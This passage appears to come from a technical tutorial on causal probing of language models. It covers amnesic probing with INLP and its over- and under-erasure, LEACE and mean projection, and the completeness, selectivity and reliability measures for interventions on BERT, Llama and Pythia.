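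In layers 10 to 12, however, the same procedure had no effect when Hao and Linzen learned the directions from the subject's position, even when they changed every position. When they learned the directions from the verb's position instead, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that BERT's upper layers don't use a linear encoding of number. They therefore warn that this approach can never prove that BERT doesn't use a linear encoding, because INLP may have failed to find it.

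The warning also applies to phrase boundaries, but less strongly at the last layer. BERT predicts each word from the last-layer vector at that word's position, so it can't use copies of the information at other positions, and no later transformer layers can rebuild what INLP removed. Non-linear traces of phrase boundaries may still have survived. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, an explanation Elazar and colleagues suggest. They found that, with the word masked, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, at layers 5 and 7 for starts and layer 6 for ends.

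### What exactly did INLP remove?

Elazar and colleagues caution against causal readings of their results. They wanted to remove an abstract property, such as part of speech, and leave everything else intact. But BERT may not represent part of speech separately from other properties, and even if it does, INLP may not find that representation. INLP removes whatever helps a linear probe predict the labels a researcher supplied.

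Those labels correlate with other properties. A word's position in the sentence is related to its grammatical role, for example, so a probe for grammatical roles may partly rely on position, and INLP would then erase some information about position too. If BERT's predictions get worse, that loss could be the reason. Restoring the correct labels doesn't fully settle the cause, as Elazar and colleagues point out, because the retrained layer may use the labels to make up for the loss of something else.

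INLP can also leave information about the property behind. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe sometimes did better in the layers after a removal than it had before. They take this as a sign that they had removed only an approximation of the property, and suggest replacing INLP with non-linear methods once these exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both leftover information and damage to other concepts among the reasons amnesic probing results are hard to interpret. Later critics of INLP have measured how serious these two problems are.

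## Where removal erases too much or too little

If a removal leaves part of a property behind, the model can keep using that part, which makes the property look unused. A removal can also erase other information, and the model may then fail because it lacks that information, which makes the property look used. INLP can leave part of a property behind and erase other information at the same time.

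### When two nouns usually agree

In "The boy that holds these keys goes home", the subject is "boy" and the other noun is "keys". Suppose we train a probe to tell whether the subject is singular or plural, and in 90% of the training sentences the two nouns are both singular or both plural. Suppose each activation has two values, $s$ for the subject and $n$ for the other noun, which are positive for singular and negative for plural. Suppose also that the model encodes the subject more strongly when the other noun might mislead it, so $s$ is ±1 when the nouns agree and ±3 when they differ, while $n$ is always ±1.

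A probe that reads only $s$ is always right. But Elazar and colleagues ran INLP with support vector machines, linear probes that keep the dividing line as far as possible from the nearest examples. These are the distances for singular subjects (plural ones mirror them):

| Other noun | Share of sentences | Activation $(s, n)$ | Distance if the probe reads only $s$ | Distance if it weighs $s$ and $n$ equally |
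|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | 90% | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| plural | 10% | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |

Equal weights keep the nearest examples further away, so the probe uses $n$ even though $n$ doesn't make it any more accurate. INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1):

$$(s, n) \;\mapsto\; \left(\frac{s-n}{2},\; \frac{n-s}{2}\right)$$

When the nouns agree, the activation becomes (0, 0), which erases the number of both nouns. When they differ, (3, −1) becomes (2, −2), which still encodes the subject's number. A new probe can score 55%, five points above the majority rule if half the subjects are singular. INLP therefore runs another round, which turns every activation into (0, 0).

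Now suppose the later layers use only $n$, to choose between "this" and "these" before the other noun. After INLP they can only guess which word to use, so amnesic probing would wrongly suggest that the choice depends on the subject's number. The controls wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, removing two random directions would do almost no harm. Giving the subject's number back and retraining the last layer would restore accuracy to 90%, because the other noun usually has the same number.

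INLP would have removed $n$ even if its first probe had read only $s$. It stops only when no new probe does better than always guessing the majority class, and $n$ alone predicts the subject's number 90% of the time.

### Removing a property the model ignores

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved the general version of this result in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They made the probe's job as easy as they could by assuming that the property and the model's task have separate dimensions, and that the property's dimensions predict its label perfectly. They also assumed that, among the examples closest to the dividing line of a probe that reads only the property, the task's dimensions separate the property's labels too. Tilting that probe slightly towards the task's dimensions moves those examples further from the line, and the other examples are far enough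 away that a slight tilt doesn't bring them as close as the nearest ones were. A probe that maximises the distance to its closest examples will therefore always use some task information.

When INLP projects out such a probe's direction, it mixes the two kinds of information. In the example, the value that was $n$ becomes $(n-s)/2$, so the subject's number now affects a later layer that it didn't affect before. Further projections can't undo the mixing, and enough of them can shrink the activations to zero.

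To test this in practice, Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on classifiers that shouldn't depend on the property. They trained each classifier on data in which the property had a single value, as in Ravichander and colleagues' control datasets, then froze it and ran INLP on data in which the property varied. If INLP removed only the property, the classifier's accuracy should have stayed the same. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for the three real datasets and summed GloVe word vectors for the artificial one.

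| Data | Classifier's task | Property removed | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | Does it contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50%, the same as guessing |
| MultiNLI | Does the hypothesis contradict the premise? | Negation words | Same as guessing* |
| Tweets (PAN16) | Does it mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%* |
| Tweets (AAE) | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60%* |

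*At every level of correlation tested except zero.

The experiments varied how often the property's label matched the task's label. On the artificial sentences, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. When the labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP. INLP had made the classifier more dependent on the property, as the theory predicts.

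A classifier can still respond to a property that never varied in its training data, which weakens the tests on real data. But if the MultiNLI classifier had relied on negation, removing negation should have ruined its performance at zero correlation too, and it didn't.

INLP doesn't always destroy a model's accuracy, as the results for phrase boundaries in BERT show. The risk of erasing too much is greatest when the removed property correlates with something the task needs. Most grammatical properties correlate with word choice, so a drop in word-prediction accuracy after INLP is by itself weak evidence that the model uses the property.

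### A few directions in a large space

A removal can also have no effect on a model that plainly needs the property. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used inferences in which one phrase replaces another. "I bought a rose" entails "I bought a flower", but "I didn't buy a rose" doesn't entail "I didn't buy a flower". They built their dataset so that the answer depends only on how the phrases are related (a rose is a kind of flower) and whether the context preserves the direction of the inference or, like "didn't", reverses it.

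They ran INLP on the final vector that the model passes to its classification head, the part that chooses the answer, and left the head unchanged. These are the percentages for a RoBERTa model with extra training on such inferences:

| What INLP removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in the model's accuracy (79.79 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.58 | 40.23 | +0.06 |
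| Direction of the context | 87.65 | 41.43 | −0.09 |
| Both together | 64.48 | 20.53 | +0.32 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.05 | 40.56 | −1.57 |

Amnesic probing would imply that this model uses neither of the two properties that determine the answer, nor even the answer itself. Of the five models tested, only one lost much accuracy (16.53 points) when INLP removed the correct answer. In the two BERT models, INLP barely changed the probe's accuracy on the answer, so those two results are weak evidence about whether the models use it.

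Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to the small number of labels. With two or three labels, INLP removes few directions from a very large space, and other directions may carry the same information. But a purely linear head that still scored 78% would itself be a linear probe, and INLP's linear probe scored only 41%. The usual RoBERTa head contains a non-linear layer, so the head was probably using non-linear information that INLP had left behind.

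The random control is no help here, because removing a few random directions has almost no effect. If a researcher removes $k$ random directions from a vector with $d$ dimensions, the average share of its squared length that disappears is

$$\frac{k}{d}$$

Three directions out of 1,024 are 0.3% of the total, so any removal that does noticeable harm will do more harm than this control. If removing the property does no harm either, the control doesn't show whether the model doesn't use the property or INLP didn't fully remove it. Elazar and colleagues' result on phrase boundaries also comes from removing a few dozen directions, so it is poor evidence that BERT's last layer doesn't use phrase boundaries.

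Rozanova and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions INLP finds and deletes everything else. The model's accuracy rose steeply as they added directions for the correct answer or for the two properties combined. Directions for the context alone did little better than random ones. But random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three sometimes matched the full model's accuracy, so one random comparison isn't enough. Mnestic probing also shows only that certain directions are sufficient for the task, and the model may rely on others when it has them all.

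### Removing the difference between averages

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each label $i$, mean projection takes the direction from the average activation of all other examples to the average for that label:

$$w_i = u_i - u_{\text{rest}}$$

It then projects out all these directions in one step. For the 12 coarse parts of speech, it removes 12 directions, compared with 240 for INLP.

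A theorem in *LEACE* explains why so few directions are enough. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every label has the same average activation. This is because a linear classifier's average output for a label equals its output on that label's average activation, so equal average activations give equal average outputs. INLP's probes usually point in somewhat different directions from the difference between the averages, so each round removes only part of that difference, along with something else.

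Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE picks the one that moves the activations least, measured by the mean squared change:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ keeps the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In the example with two nouns, the formula works out as

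$$(s, n) \;\mapsto\; (s, n) - \frac{s+n}{2}\,(1.2,\; 0.8)$$

LEACE turns (1, 1) into (−0.2, 0.2) and (3, −1) into (1.8, −1.8). The averages for singular and plural subjects are now both zero, since 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. The second value still has the right sign for the other noun, so a model that chooses between "this" and "these" by that sign makes no mistakes. But LEACE changes the value's size from 1 to 0.2 or 1.8. If the nouns agreed in only half of the training sentences, $n$ would have the same average for both labels, and neither LEACE nor mean projection would change it. So the training data is worth balancing even with the better methods.

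The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting a word that is visible in its input. This accuracy was 94.12% before any removal. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the activations before and after removal.

| Property | Method | Directions | After removal | After random removal | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | INLP | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 0.31 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 0.83 |
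| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 0.92 |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 0.37 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 0.80 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 0.95 |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 0.80 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 0.91 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 0.89 |

The results change most for dependency labels, where the original comparison with random removal was uninformative. Removing them with the better methods lowers BERT's performance by 7 to 15 points when the word is visible and by 9 to 12 when it is masked.

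Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original INLP result for fine-grained part-of-speech tags. Their run had to remove more directions, which they attributed to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights, and removing random directions did more harm than INLP. Mean projection and LEACE support the original conclusion that removing these tags hurts BERT, with drops of 29 and 23 points.

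Removing coarse part of speech still causes a drop, but of 7 and 4 points instead of the original 32. Much of the original drop may therefore have come from removing other information, although INLP may also have removed some non-linear traces that BERT was using. The property whose removal causes the largest drop also changes, from dependency labels to fine part of speech.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues support the new methods by noting that they always do more harm than random removal. With 12 to 45 directions removed, that control is nearly as uninformative as it was for Rozanova and colleagues. Dobrzeniecka's breakdown by part of speech is better evidence. Removing the coarse tags with mean projection or LEACE lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points but didn't lower it on verbs, while INLP lowered accuracy on verbs by 10 points. The percentages suggest small samples, but general damage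 wouldn't produce this pattern.

Restoring the correct labels and retraining also brought accuracy back to almost 97% for all three properties with the new methods, but to only 87% for dependency labels with INLP. It is unclear how much of that recovery came from the retraining. Adding the labels required changing the prediction layer, which by itself cut accuracy to between 0.1% and 6%, so there is no fair comparison without labels.

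These experiments leave out phrase boundaries because the data weren't available, so the best-known negative result in *Amnesic Probing* hasn't been checked with the newer methods.

### What the better methods leave behind

LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail. In the example, the second value after LEACE is 0.2 or −1.8 for singular subjects and −0.2 or 1.8 for plural ones, so a non-linear probe can still identify the subject's number every time. Even a linear probe can do so if it is restricted to sentences in which the other noun is plural, because a threshold between −1.8 and −0.2 then separates singular from plural subjects.

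*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) shows that no method can avoid this second kind of leak if the property and the task are correlated. An activation that revealed only the other noun's number would still predict the subject's number 90% of the time. To hide the subject's number overall, the activation has to carry extra information that cancels out this correlation, and that information reveals the subject's number once the other noun's number is known. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) found such leaks in biographies labelled by profession and gender. Most erasure methods passed the linear test overall, but gender was still easy to read within a single profession.

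Non-linear erasure is possible, but it can damage the activations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a property becomes steadily harder to recover as its method keeps fewer dimensions. On the same kind of biographies, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reduced the accuracy of three families of non-linear probes for gender to within about 3 points of always guessing the majority gender, while the probes still predicted profession with 73 to 75% accuracy. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that erasing gender did less damage to activations from Llama and DeepSeek models than to those from BERT.

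Better erasers also don't stop later layers from rebuilding a property, as BERT did with parts of speech. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) studied networks made by merging models and erased the part of the activations that came from interactions between the merged models. Later layers rebuilt that part almost exactly after an erasure at layer 3 or 8, and to 84% of its size after one at layer 20. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied a model that reuses its layers. Deleting one concept's direction during the second pass left every correct answer unchanged, because later passes restored the direction. They didn't restore a wider set of directions when those were deleted, so a very precise removal can be easier to undo than a broader one.

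*LEACE* erases the property at every layer in turn, a method it calls concept scrubbing. This stops later layers from passing on a rebuilt linear encoding, but we can no longer tell which layer used the property, and any collateral damage adds up across layers.

### Does the existing model use what is left?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that the critics have proved less than they claim. In their view, the critics tested whether fine-tuning could make a model use the property again after its removal, whereas amnesic probing tests whether the existing model uses it. They also point out that the critics studied only linear removal, not non-linear methods or methods that change a property's value.

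The argument about fine-tuning works well against some of the evidence for leftover traces. For example, an MLP could still detect gender in word embeddings after INLP, but that MLP was newly trained, so its success doesn't show that any existing model uses those traces.

It doesn't account for the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who kept their classifiers frozen during INLP and reported the retrained versions separately. Rozanova and colleagues also left their classification heads unchanged, and one head still gave correct answers after INLP had supposedly removed the information about them. Freezing the model can even worsen collateral damage, since a frozen layer can't adapt to the altered activations.

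The point about linear removal is fairer. Kumar and colleagues found similar failures when they trained networks against an adversary, but that is also a way of removing a property. They only conjecture that every other probe-based method will fail similarly.

Changing a property's value helps when a removal erases too little, because the model receives a clear signal for the opposite value, but it doesn't help when the probe relies on correlated features. In the example, reversing the probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), which makes both nouns plural. A model that uses only the other noun would then switch from "this" to "these", and the subject's number would again look like the cause. The same doubt applies to Hao and Linzen's reversal in BERT wherever their probes picked up features correlated with the subject's number.

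The reply is therefore a stronger defense of interventions that change a property than of those that remove it. Canby and colleagues themselves found that two linear removal methods, INLP and RLACE, changed the target property far less completely than methods that set a new value. They doubt that removal is an effective way to study what a model uses.

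## How completeness and selectivity audit an intervention

Even an intervention that changes a property's value can change it too little or damage something else. Researchers therefore need to check what the intervention did to the activations before drawing conclusions from the model's output.

Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, asked whether a model's answers depend on the properties that determine the right answer. They call a model competent at a task if its answers change when those properties change and stay the same when other properties do. When the model chooses between "goes" and "go", for example, the subject's number should matter. When it completes "orangutans are ___", the number shouldn't matter, because "an orangutan is a primate" is just as true.

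To measure competence, they write down a causal graph $\mathcal{G}$ of the task, which specifies the properties that determine the answer. They then compare the model $M$ with the graph under interventions:

$$\text{competence} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(M(x \mid \text{do}(z)),\; \mathcal{G}(x \mid \text{do}(z))\big) \right]$$

Here $\text{do}(z)$ is an intervention that sets the properties to the values $z$, and $S$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answers match the ones the graph predicts.

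### Changing a property by attacking a probe

Davies and colleagues change a property with what they call gradient-based interventions. They train a probe, then use its gradients to work out how to alter an activation so that the probe reads a different value. Other researchers had developed the technique to fool image classifiers, where it is known as an adversarial attack. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

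$$h' = h - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(g(h), z')\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's loss for the target value $z'$. Each number in the vector changes by exactly $\epsilon$, in whichever direction lowers that loss. (The paper's formula has a plus sign, but its text describes lowering the loss.) Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps every number within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

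The method works with any probe that has gradients, including an MLP, so it can target non-linear encodings that INLP would miss. Researchers can also attack a linear probe and then an MLP and check whether the model's output changes by about the same amount each time.

However, the method does nothing to protect other properties. In the earlier example, the linear probe has $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $h = (3, 1)$. Suppose the model also encodes a second property along $(0.8, -0.6)$, at a right angle to $w$. The first property's score is 2.6 and the second's is 1.8. FGSM with $\epsilon = 2$ moves the activation to $(1, -1)$, which lowers the first score to −0.2, as intended, but also lowers the second to 1.4. Moving along $w$ until the first score reached −0.2 would have left the second at 1.8. FGSM changes the second score because it moves every coordinate of the activation equally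 far, including those the probe hardly uses.

### What the competence scores contain

Davies and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on 14 sets of fill-in-the-blank sentences, each built around one relation between words. One set covers what kind of thing something is, as in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". Other sets cover what things are made of, what they are used for and where they are found.

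For each relation, they trained an MLP probe to tell whether the relation held between the hidden word and a candidate answer, given the last-layer vector for each. They then used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ to alter the hidden word's vector so that the probe would predict "no relation", and fed the altered vector to the part of the model that predicts words. A fully competent model would change all its top answers when they removed the task's own relation and keep them all when they removed any of the other 13.

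The two models were almost equally accurate (0.310 and 0.309), but BERT was more competent on 12 of the 14 tasks, averaging 0.381 to RoBERTa's 0.334. On the two tasks where RoBERTa was more competent, it was also much more accurate. Across all 14 tasks, differences in competence and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.51, just short of significance (p = 0.064). Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence could explain why small changes in wording can make these models fail.

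They compare the scores with those of a model whose answers change completely at every intervention. It would score 1/14, or 0.071, and both models do far better. But a model whose answers never changed would score 13/14, or 0.93, because 13 of the 14 interventions are supposed to have no effect. BERT's 0.381 is a long way below that. The average share of its top answers that survived the 13 irrelevant interventions must lie between

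$$\frac{14 \times 0.381 - 1}{13} \approx 0.33 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{14 \times 0.381}{13} \approx 0.41$$

depending on how much the relevant one changed. Interventions on relations that shouldn't matter therefore replaced most of BERT's answers.

Davies and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT relies on irrelevant relations. FGSM may instead have damaged other information in the vector, and the competence score can't distinguish between these explanations. In their setup, the other 13 relations already count as absent from each sentence, so setting them to absent should change nothing. Yet FGSM still changes each of the vector's 768 numbers by 0.1. They chose 0.1 because random changes of 0.3 already did considerable damage.

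### Measuring the intervention itself

Canby, Davies and colleagues proposed a way to measure the second kind of fault. They train validation probes, which play no part in the intervention, on unaltered activations only, then apply them to the activation before and after the intervention. One probe predicts the target property, and another predicts a property that should stay the same. Each probe returns a probability for each possible value of its property.

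They compare readings using total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, TV is how much the probability of either value changes.

Completeness is how close the reading of the target property comes to the intended one. If an intervention is meant to set property $Z$ to a new value, the intended reading $P^*_Z$ gives that value a probability of 1:

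$$c = 1 - \text{TV}(\hat{P}_Z, P^*_Z)$$

where $\hat{P}_Z$ is the reading after the intervention. If the intervention is meant to remove the property, the intended reading is the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives each of the $k$ possible values the same probability:

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\text{TV}(\hat{P}_Z, \mathcal{U})$$

The fraction stretches the scale so that it still runs from 0 to 1.

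Intervention selectivity is how little the reading of another property $Z_j$ changes. (This is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.)

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{TV}(\hat{P}_{Z_j}, P_{Z_j})}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P_{Z_j},\; \max P_{Z_j}\big)$$

$P_{Z_j}$ is the original reading, and $m$ is the furthest it could have moved. After averaging each score over the test sentences, Canby and colleagues combine the averages $C$ and $S$ into their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

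$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

Suppose a researcher alters BERT's activation for "The boy with the keys ___ the door" to make the subject plural. Afterwards, one validation probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the subject is plural. The intended probability is 1, so completeness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A second validation probe predicts the grammatical number of "keys", and its probabilities for plural and singular change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3. Each changed by 0.1, out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2 × 0.9 × 0.875 / (0.9 + 0.875), or about 0.89.

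Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it stays close to the lower of the two scores. An intervention that did nothing would have perfect selectivity but almost no completeness. Its reliability would be close to zero, whereas an ordinary average of the two scores would be about 0.5.

### Six methods compared on BERT

Canby and colleagues took Wikipedia sentences like the one about the boy and the keys, hid the verb, and altered only the activation at its position. The target property was the subject's grammatical number, which determines the verb form. The other property was the number of a noun between the subject and the verb, such as "keys".

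They compared six methods:

- INLP and RLACE remove the property. RLACE searches for the directions whose removal leaves even the best linear probe as inaccurate as possible.
- AlterRep changes the property's value using INLP's own probes. It deletes what INLP would delete, then adds it back at a chosen strength on the side of the target value, much like Hao and Linzen's reversal.
- FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the value by attacking an MLP probe. AutoAttack combines several attacks.

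Every method has a setting for its strength, and stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective. The table gives the scores in BERT's last layer, at the setting where each method was most reliable:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
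| PGD | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

No method was reliable in all layers. The three attacks were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. FGSM and PGD had the highest scores overall, at layer 4, so these must have been higher than AlterRep's 0.835 in the last layer.

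Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers than in its last ones, where a linear step has to be able to use the output. If so, findings of linear representations in a model's last layer may not hold in earlier layers. They add that their results neither confirm nor refute the general claim that models represent properties linearly.

This part of the study is unsettled. The figures above come from a preprint of February 2025. In the abstract of the version published that December, Canby and colleagues report that non-linear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. The abstract no longer mentions an advantage for linear methods in later layers, or the claims that no method is reliable in all layers and that removal is far less reliable. It keeps the tradeoff between completeness and selectivity.

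An intervention's reliability at layer 4 also doesn't show that BERT uses the encoding there. When Lasri and colleagues removed grammatical number at the hidden verb's position in that layer, BERT's choice of verb hardly changed. Their removal was linear, and later layers could still get the number from the subject, so the result may understate how much the encoding matters. But an intervention can change the validation probes' outputs as intended and still have little effect on the verb BERT chooses.

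### Reliability and the model's behaviour

Canby and colleagues connected the scores with behaviour by feeding the altered last-layer activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Before the intervention, BERT chose the right verb form in 98.62% of sentences. After AlterRep, it chose the wrong form almost every time at most of the intervention strengths. The removal methods, which scored lowest on reliability, had less consistent effects. Canby and colleagues conclude that more reliable methods change the model's behaviour more.

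Part of this relationship follows from what the methods are designed to do. If BERT relies on the subject's number to choose between two verb forms, perfectly reversing the encoded number makes it choose the wrong form every time. Perfectly removing the number only makes it guess, which is right about half the time, so removal could never have lowered accuracy as much as AlterRep did.

The relationship is also weaker within the attacks. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack could reduce BERT's accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only at strengths above those at which they were most reliable. At these higher strengths, they were almost fully complete but much less selective. As Canby and colleagues also observe, the effect on behaviour therefore follows completeness more closely than reliability. A larger change in behaviour doesn't prove that an intervention is better, since the extra effect could come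 from damage to other properties.

### Probes that share a mistake

Canby and colleagues used probes to evaluate interventions that were also made with probes, so they took several precautions. They trained the validation probes on 40% of the sentences and the intervention probes on a different 40%, then tested on the rest. They sampled the validation data so that the two nouns' numbers were independent, which stops a probe for the subject's number from relying on the other noun. They left the correlation between the nouns' numbers in the intervention data because researchers can't always remove it in practice. They also tried linear and MLP validation probes with many settings, and the main trends were the same.

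These precautions deal with overfitting and one known correlation, but they don't ensure that the validation probe reads the encoding the model uses. In the earlier example of two matching activations, both probes may read $b$ while the later layers use only $a$. An intervention that reverses $b$ then gets a completeness of 1 without changing the model's output. New data doesn't help, because $a$ and $b$ agree there too.

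The attacks are especially prone to this problem, because an adversarial change that fools one classifier often fools others trained on the same task. Strong attacks on the last layer changed BERT's verb choices as well as the probes' readings, which is some reassurance. Canby and colleagues didn't report how intervening on earlier layers, where the attacks were the most reliable methods, affected behaviour.

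Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing the altered activation with one from a real sentence. If an intervention is meant to turn "boy" into "boys", they would run the sentence with "boys" through BERT. This requires pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, and Canby and colleagues designed their audit to work without such pairs.

### Only one other property

The selectivity scores in the table cover a single property, the other noun's number. AlterRep's score of 0.716 doesn't show how much the intervention changed the verb's tense, the topic of the sentence or anything else that BERT encodes. The formula can include more properties, but it averages over them, so an intervention that destroyed one property and left nine others intact would have a selectivity of 0.9.

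The probe for the other noun is also fairly weak. It was right 88.4% of the time in the last layer, but always answering "singular" would have been right 81.5% of the time. About 83% of the test sentences have no such noun and can't contribute to the score.

The test of collateral damage is also undemanding. In the test sentences with a second noun, the two nouns are both singular or both plural about 70% of the time. They would match about 64% of the time even if their grammatical numbers were independent, because most nouns are singular. Kumar and colleagues found the worst damage where properties were strongly correlated, so an intervention that is selective on these sentences may not be selective on data with stronger correlations.

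### When a reading of 50/50 counts as removal

INLP has a completeness score of 0.331 and AlterRep has a score of 1.000, although they use the same probes. Canby and colleagues think INLP scores lower because of a problem with removal in general. A sentence with "boys" shows what a plural activation should look like, but no English sentence has a subject with no number. Removal therefore produces activations unlike any that the validation probes were trained on.

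If that is the reason, a low score may mean that the probe is responding to unfamiliar input rather than that the property is still there. Suppose an intervention erased all information about grammatical number, and the probe then answered "singular" with a probability of 0.99 for every sentence. Its answers would contain no information about the subject, but completeness would be only 0.02.

A probe is more likely to default to the frequency of each label. About 70% of subjects are singular, and Canby and colleagues kept that proportion in the validation data. After a perfect removal, such a probe would give singular a probability of 0.7 and plural 0.3, for a completeness of 0.6. Canby and colleagues reply that a validation probe should report what the model encodes, and a model that encodes nothing about number should favour neither value. In their view, label frequencies would be the right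 target only for a probe trained on the altered activations. This explains their uniform target, but the probe isn't trained to answer 50/50 when the information is missing.

The completeness scale is also stricter for removing a property than for changing its value. Suppose a probe gives "singular" the probability $\sigma(t)$, where $t$ is its score, and $t$ starts at 5. Removal is fully complete only if it brings $t$ to 0, where the probability is 0.5. If it lowers $t$ to 1.6, the probability is still 0.83 and completeness is 0.34, about the same as INLP's. An intervention that aims for "plural" and moves $t$ to −1.6 ends equally far from 0, but its completeness is 0.83 and would keep rising if $t$ fell further.

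So the difference between 0.331 and 1.000 overstates how much worse removal is. One could test whether INLP left usable traces of number by measuring how often the validation probe's answers still match the true number after removal. If they match no more often than a constant answer would, that probe can no longer recover number, however confident its answers are.

### The same measures on newer models

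*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) tests the completeness, selectivity and reliability of an intervention method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The method uses the model's own output scores to make its changes, rather than a probe, because a probe may follow a boundary the model doesn't use.

To change the subject from singular to plural before a verb, it raises the model's score for "are" and lowers its score for "is". In the last layer, each word's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gap between the two scores therefore grows fastest in the direction

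$$d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$$

where $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the weights for the two words. Raising the score for "are" alone could backfire. If $w_{\text{is}}$ were twice $w_{\text{are}}$, any step that raised "are" would raise "is" by twice as much. When Khorasani and colleagues tried this simpler version on Llama, completeness fell from 0.94 to 0.74 and selectivity hardly changed.

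They call the full method Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). These are its last-layer scores on the same collection of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, with three older methods for comparison:

| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia: completeness | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
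| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |

(For PGD on Pythia, the appendix gives different figures, which are identical to those for Llama and probably a copying error.)

On Llama, AlterRep is again more reliable than the attacks, as it was in BERT's last layer, but on Pythia it is less reliable than either attack. FGSM is the least selective method on Llama and almost perfectly selective on Pythia. A method's scores on one model are therefore a poor predictor of its scores on another. Some of this variation may come from the probes. On some Pythia tasks, the probes that guide the older methods were only about 70% accurate until Khorasani and colleagues gave them more training data.

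They also tested the methods on CausalGym, a collection of sentence pairs that each isolate one grammatical contrast, such as "John walked because" and "Jane walked because", where the next word should be "he" or "she". To measure selectivity, they tracked which kind of preposition had occurred most recently. But the sentences about John and Jane contain no preposition, so the correct label is always "none". A probe can learn to output "none" whatever the activation contains, which makes every intervention look perfectly selective. This probably explains why all four methods score 1.000 for selectivity on both models in four of the sentence sets, where reliability therefore depends only on completeness.

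Some of the completeness scores are also suspicious. AlterRep scores exactly 0.500 on several sets with Pythia. The two values are equally common in these sets, so we would expect a score of 0.5 if the validation probe gave the same output regardless of AlterRep's target value.

Khorasani and colleagues judged the interventions only by validation probes, not by the models' output, so their results don't show whether more reliable methods change behaviour more. Checking the output would reveal little about HDMI in the last layer anyway, because the method pushes the activation directly towards "are". A strong enough push makes "are" more probable than "is" whether or not the model ever represented the subject's number.

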